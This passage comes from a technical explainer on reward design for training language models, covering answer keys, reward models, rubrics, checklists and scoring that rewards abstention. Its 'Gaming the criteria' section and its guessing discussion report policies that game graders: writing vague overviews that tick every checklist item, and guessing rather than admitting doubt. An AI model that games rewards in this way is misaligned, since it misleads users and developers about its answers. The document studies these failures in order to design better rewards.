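Here a is the reference answer to prompt x, and ans is a program that extracts the final answer from the text y. The rest of the text has no effect on the reward. For code, the program instead runs a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass.

For the boiling-point prompt, the answer key could be 90 °C, with a tolerance of one degree. The program should also accept "194 °F", and it should reject an answer that lists both 90 and 100, because otherwise the policy could learn to list several figures. A and B pass, while C and D both score 0. To keep C above D, a developer has to put answers without a figure in a separate group.

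A program that extracts a model's answer can also miss a correct one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice science questions and used a program to find the chosen letter in a fixed format. When the program found no letter in that format, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether the text contained the right option.

### A two-stage rule for labelling pairs

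Suppose a faulty reward model scores B at 3, C at 2.5, A at 2 and D at 1. If it labels all six pairs by itself, two labels are wrong: B over A and C over A. A developer with an answer key can do better:

1. The checker sorts the answers into three groups: right figure, no figure and wrong figure.
2. When two answers come from different groups, the groups decide the label. A right figure beats no figure, and no figure beats a wrong one.
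3. When both answers have the right figure, the reward model decides.
4. The developer discards the remaining pairs, in which neither answer has the right figure and both have the same fault.

The checker now decides five of the six pairs, including A over C and C over D. The reward model labels only the pair A and B, and it still prefers the padded answer. That leaves one wrong label instead of two, and the error is only about style. It is also easier to correct, because a length penalty would now apply only to correct answers. Applied to all four, it would favour D, the shortest.

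The same idea works in reinforcement learning. The developer can give wrong answers a reward of 0 and right answers a reward of 1 + 0.5 · s, where s is the reward model's score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A wrong answer then always gets a lower reward than a right one, however well written it is.

The checker contributes labels only when the answers to a prompt differ in correctness. If each of N answers is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong answer is

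1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

If each of eight answers is independently correct with probability p, the chance of getting both a correct and an incorrect answer is 99% when p is 0.5 but only 34% when p is 0.95 or 0.05. Very easy prompts still produce pairs for the reward model to label, but very hard ones often produce none.

### When there is no key

Many factual prompts have no reference answer. One substitute is to sample many answers and treat the most common result as correct. Answers that match it become the chosen ones in DPO pairs, and the others become the rejected ones. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways this can fail. The most common result in the sample may differ from the policy's usual result, or the policy's usual result may be wrong.

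More samples help only with the sampling problem. Suppose the correct answer is 90 and the policy always answers either 90 or 100. If it answers 90 with probability 0.6, a majority vote is right 79% of the time with 15 answers and 98% of the time with 101. If it answers 90 with probability 0.4, those figures fall to 21% and 2%. A nearly unanimous vote can therefore be wrong, and the researchers point out that the votes themselves would not reveal the mistake. Their training method gives less weight to doubtful pairs on prompts where the vote is close. It matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 tests, but it addresses only the sampling problem.

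### Models that predict correctness

Another option is to train a model on prompts that have an answer key and then use it on prompts that don't. Lambert distinguishes two kinds of model that researchers have often confused.

The first is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pairs in which the chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is not. It learns from score gaps, so its scores are comparable only within one prompt. The second, an outcome reward model, learns from one answer at a time. It turns its raw score w into a probability of correctness, p = σ(w), and its loss is

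loss = −z · log p − (1 − z) · log(1 − p)

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

Suppose both models give A a raw score of 2 and D a raw score of −2. The pairwise loss is 0.02, and the outcome loss is 0.13 for each answer. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, but D's outcome loss rises to 8 because the model now gives a false answer a probability near 1 of being correct. The outcome model therefore has to get the level of each score right as well as the order. This lets a developer apply one cutoff to all prompts, such as discarding answers with a probability below 0.5. A shared cutoff isn't safe with Bradley-Terry scores. The outcome model can also learn from prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong.

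Developers usually train the outcome model to predict the final label at every token of the answer, then combine the predictions, for instance by taking their average or the lowest one. The label depends only on the result, so a solution that reaches the correct answer of 90 °C through bad reasoning still counts as correct. A process reward model instead scores each step of the reasoning, but it needs labels for the steps.

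Neither model solves the problem of answer C by itself. If the training data labels C with a 0, the outcome model learns to give C and D the same low probability. The outcome model is also learned, so a policy can find answers that it scores too highly, which is harder with a sound answer key.

### Writing and grading a rubric

Some prompts have no single right answer to compare a response with. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. For such a request, a rubric lists the criteria a response should meet. Some are strict rules, such as including exactly five artefacts from different cultures, and others are looser principles, such as leaving out irrelevant detail.

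Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had language models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. Given the question and a reference answer, the models wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric and labelled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. One question is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the safe first dose is about 150. The rubric has separate criteria for applying the formula, recommending the safe dose and explaining the difference.

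A model judge then checks the criteria one by one. If cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets criterion j and 0 when it does not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here is a possible rubric for the boiling-point prompt, using the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assigned to the four kinds of criterion:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
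| Essential: gives a temperature of about 90 °C | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Important: names lower air pressure as the cause | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Optional: takes no more than two sentences | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pitfall: gives no false temperature | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The rewards follow the intended ranking, but this depends on how the last criterion in the table is worded. If it forbade only the claim that water always boils at 100 °C, the answer "About 80 °C, because the air pressure is lower" would score 0.66 instead of 0.34, which would move it from below the vague answer to above it.

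The judge can instead read the whole rubric and give a single mark from 1 to 10. The judge then decides how much each criterion counts, so the developer doesn't have to choose numerical weights. However, it is harder to see why an answer got its mark. An answer key amounts to a rubric with one criterion that a program grades.

### Rubrics as the reward

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, sampling 16 answers to each prompt and having GPT-4o-mini grade them. The method worked best when the judge saw the rubric and gave each answer one overall mark. Compared with using a judge that had no rubric or reference answer, this gave a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test built on medical conversations, and 7% on the science test GPQA-Diamond. Rubrics written for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of general criteria.

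In a further experiment, they used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounts for about two thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9%, and the rubric adds the other four points. Small differences in these results may not be meaningful, because what appears to be the same recipe scored 35.9% here and 37.2% in another comparison. In the second comparison, keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. The range of criteria seems to matter more than their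 exact weights.

HealthBench also favours this kind of training, since it grades answers with rubrics and the researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and testing. The result on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more independent, because its multiple-choice questions have an answer key.

### Checklists that label preference pairs

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses rubrics to build a preference dataset instead. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, smaller Qwen models wrote answers of varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then listed the ways an answer could fail and weighted each one from 0 to 100. The larger model produced better checklists when given these answers than when given the instruction alone.

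They then labelled pairs as follows:

1. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each prompt.
2. The 72-billion-parameter model scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100. It did so 25 times, and the researchers took the average.
3. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a given word, its verdict of 0 or 100 was averaged with the judge's score.
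4. The weighted average over all items decided which answer was chosen and which rejected.
5. The researchers kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one item.

For comparison, they trained the same policy with DPO on pairs labelled by reward models or by the same judge without a checklist.

| Labels for DPO | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
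|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The first three tests measure whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two measure general conversation. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length. Only the checklist labels improved all five results. But the paper's title is too strong, because labels from the Skywork model gave better results than the checklist labels on both conversation tests. Checklists did best on the instruction-following tests, whose tasks divide most naturally into separate requirements.

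The checklist scores were less accurate than the two reward models on most of RewardBench, especially on safety, where their accuracy was 71.4% compared with 93.0% for Skywork. This is another case in which a less accurate labeller produced better training data for some purposes. A developer would still need separate training data for safety.

### Gaming the criteria

A policy can meet the criteria without giving a useful answer. In early experiments with checklists, the trained models sometimes wrote a general overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. An overview can mention every item without developing any of them, much like answer C. The researchers then added one requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight. The answer must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and in a suitable tone.

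A program can mis-score an answer even more easily than a judge can. One prompt in the checklist study asked for a short greeting in Spanish, and the program gave full marks to both a correct translation and a string of nonsense in several languages. The judge gave the nonsense a 0 when it used the checklist, but gave both answers 100 without it. For the instruction-tuned policy, using programs and the judge together produced the best FollowBench result, 75.3, compared with 73.8 without the programs and 73.6 without the judge. For a version of Qwen without instruction tuning, however, leaving out the programs raised the result from 51.7 to 55.3.

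Rubrics can reduce the dependence on the grader but do not remove it. Gunjal and colleagues found that judges of every size were better at picking a doctor-approved answer over an altered version when they had a rubric, and small judges improved most. The rubric's author matters too. Rubrics that different language models wrote without reference answers led to HealthBench scores between 31.1% and 34.2%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics based on references. If neither the rubric's author nor the grader knows that the boiling point is 90 °C, a well-explained false figure can still score well.

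Grading also takes a lot of computing time. In the checklist study, grading the pairs took almost four days on eight H100 processors. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half, with little loss on two of the instruction tests but less consistent gains on FollowBench.

Rubrics can also catch errors that an answer key misses because it checks only the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalize false reasoning steps.

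### Guesses, vague replies and honest doubt

A checker that gives 1 for the right answer and 0 for everything else encourages guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that admitting ignorance is never the best response under such scoring, because any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

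Their proposal is to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is q, the expected score of answering is

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. With t at 0.5, the penalty is 1, and with t at 0.9, it is 9. At 0.75, it is 3, although the paper prints 2. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state t in the instructions, so that one model can adapt to different thresholds.

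They wrote about tests, but the same arithmetic applies to a reward in training, because reinforcement learning raises the expected reward. It doesn't yet separate honest doubt from vagueness. "I don't know the exact figure" warns the user to look elsewhere, while answer C gives the impression of a reply. A developer can give vagueness a small penalty of its own:

| Reply | Right or wrong only | With t at 0.75 | With a penalty for vagueness |
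|---|---|---|---|
| "About 90 °C" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know the exact figure" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer C | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| "100 °C, as always" | 0 | −3 | −3 |

Suppose the policy's best guess has a 60% chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong scoring, guessing scores 0.6 on average, while a vague reply or admitting uncertainty scores 0. Under the scoring in the last column, guessing averages −0.6, a vague reply scores −0.5 and admitting uncertainty scores 0, so admitting uncertainty is best. If the chance of being right rises to 90%, guessing averages 0.6 under that same scoring and is best again.

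The penalty for vagueness has to stay well below the penalty for an error. It can also encourage guessing. If a policy never admits ignorance, its only alternative to guessing is a vague answer, so it would start to guess at a 62.5% chance of being right instead of 75%. The developer should therefore make sure that the policy sometimes admits ignorance before reinforcement learning begins.

A program can detect a missing number, but distinguishing honest doubt from vagueness usually takes a model judge and a rubric. The judge also needs to recognize when "it depends" is the right answer. For example, if a user asks for the boiling point of water without giving an altitude, a good reply explains that it depends on air pressure.

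A ranking can also set a threshold that nobody chose. The reward model described earlier, which can't distinguish right figures from wrong ones and scores a vague reply higher once most figures are wrong, in effect uses a t of 0.5. A developer who thinks errors are more harmful than this threshold implies has to add a larger penalty for them to the reward, because the order of the answers doesn't record how harmful an error is.

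Penalizing errors early in training can teach a policy to abstain on every question. *KARL* (2026) reports that this often happened with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. If the policy starts with a 30% chance of being right, answering earns −0.4 on average, so training pushes it to abstain. It then produces few correct answers to learn from. Right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. One possible compromise is to start with a small penalty and increase it as accuracy improves.

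*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the reward for "I don't know" instead. Moderate values reduced wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. If abstaining earns a and an error costs k, answering is worthwhile when

q > (a + k) / (1 + k)

With no penalty for errors and a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, the policy should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 30%. Raising either the penalty or the reward for abstaining makes it more cautious.

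### How developers combine the methods

Developers often use these methods at different stages, as in the Tülu 3 and DeepSeek R1 recipes described earlier. According to Lambert, NVIDIA's recipes, including the one for Nemotron Nano 3, use reinforcement learning with both human preference data and feedback from language models.

Another approach is to choose the reward according to the prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a 2026 project that used checkable rewards for questions with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended ones. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. Here, a program would check the answer to the boiling-point prompt, while the response to the museum curator's request would be scored with a rubric.

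According to Lambert, writing a rubric for every prompt takes a lot of work, so developers often start with a general one for each field and have a language model add the details for each prompt. He reports that reinforcement learning with rubrics now meaningfully improves skills such as scientific reasoning and factuality.

Human preferences are still useful in these mixtures. Lambert describes human labels as noisy but with little systematic bias, and model labels as consistent but more biased. Some research across a wide range of skills found it best to have people label the difficult cases and a model label most of the rest. Lambert advises newcomers to start with model feedback and expects larger projects to add human labels later, though he knows of no study that has measured the right balance across many kinds of task.
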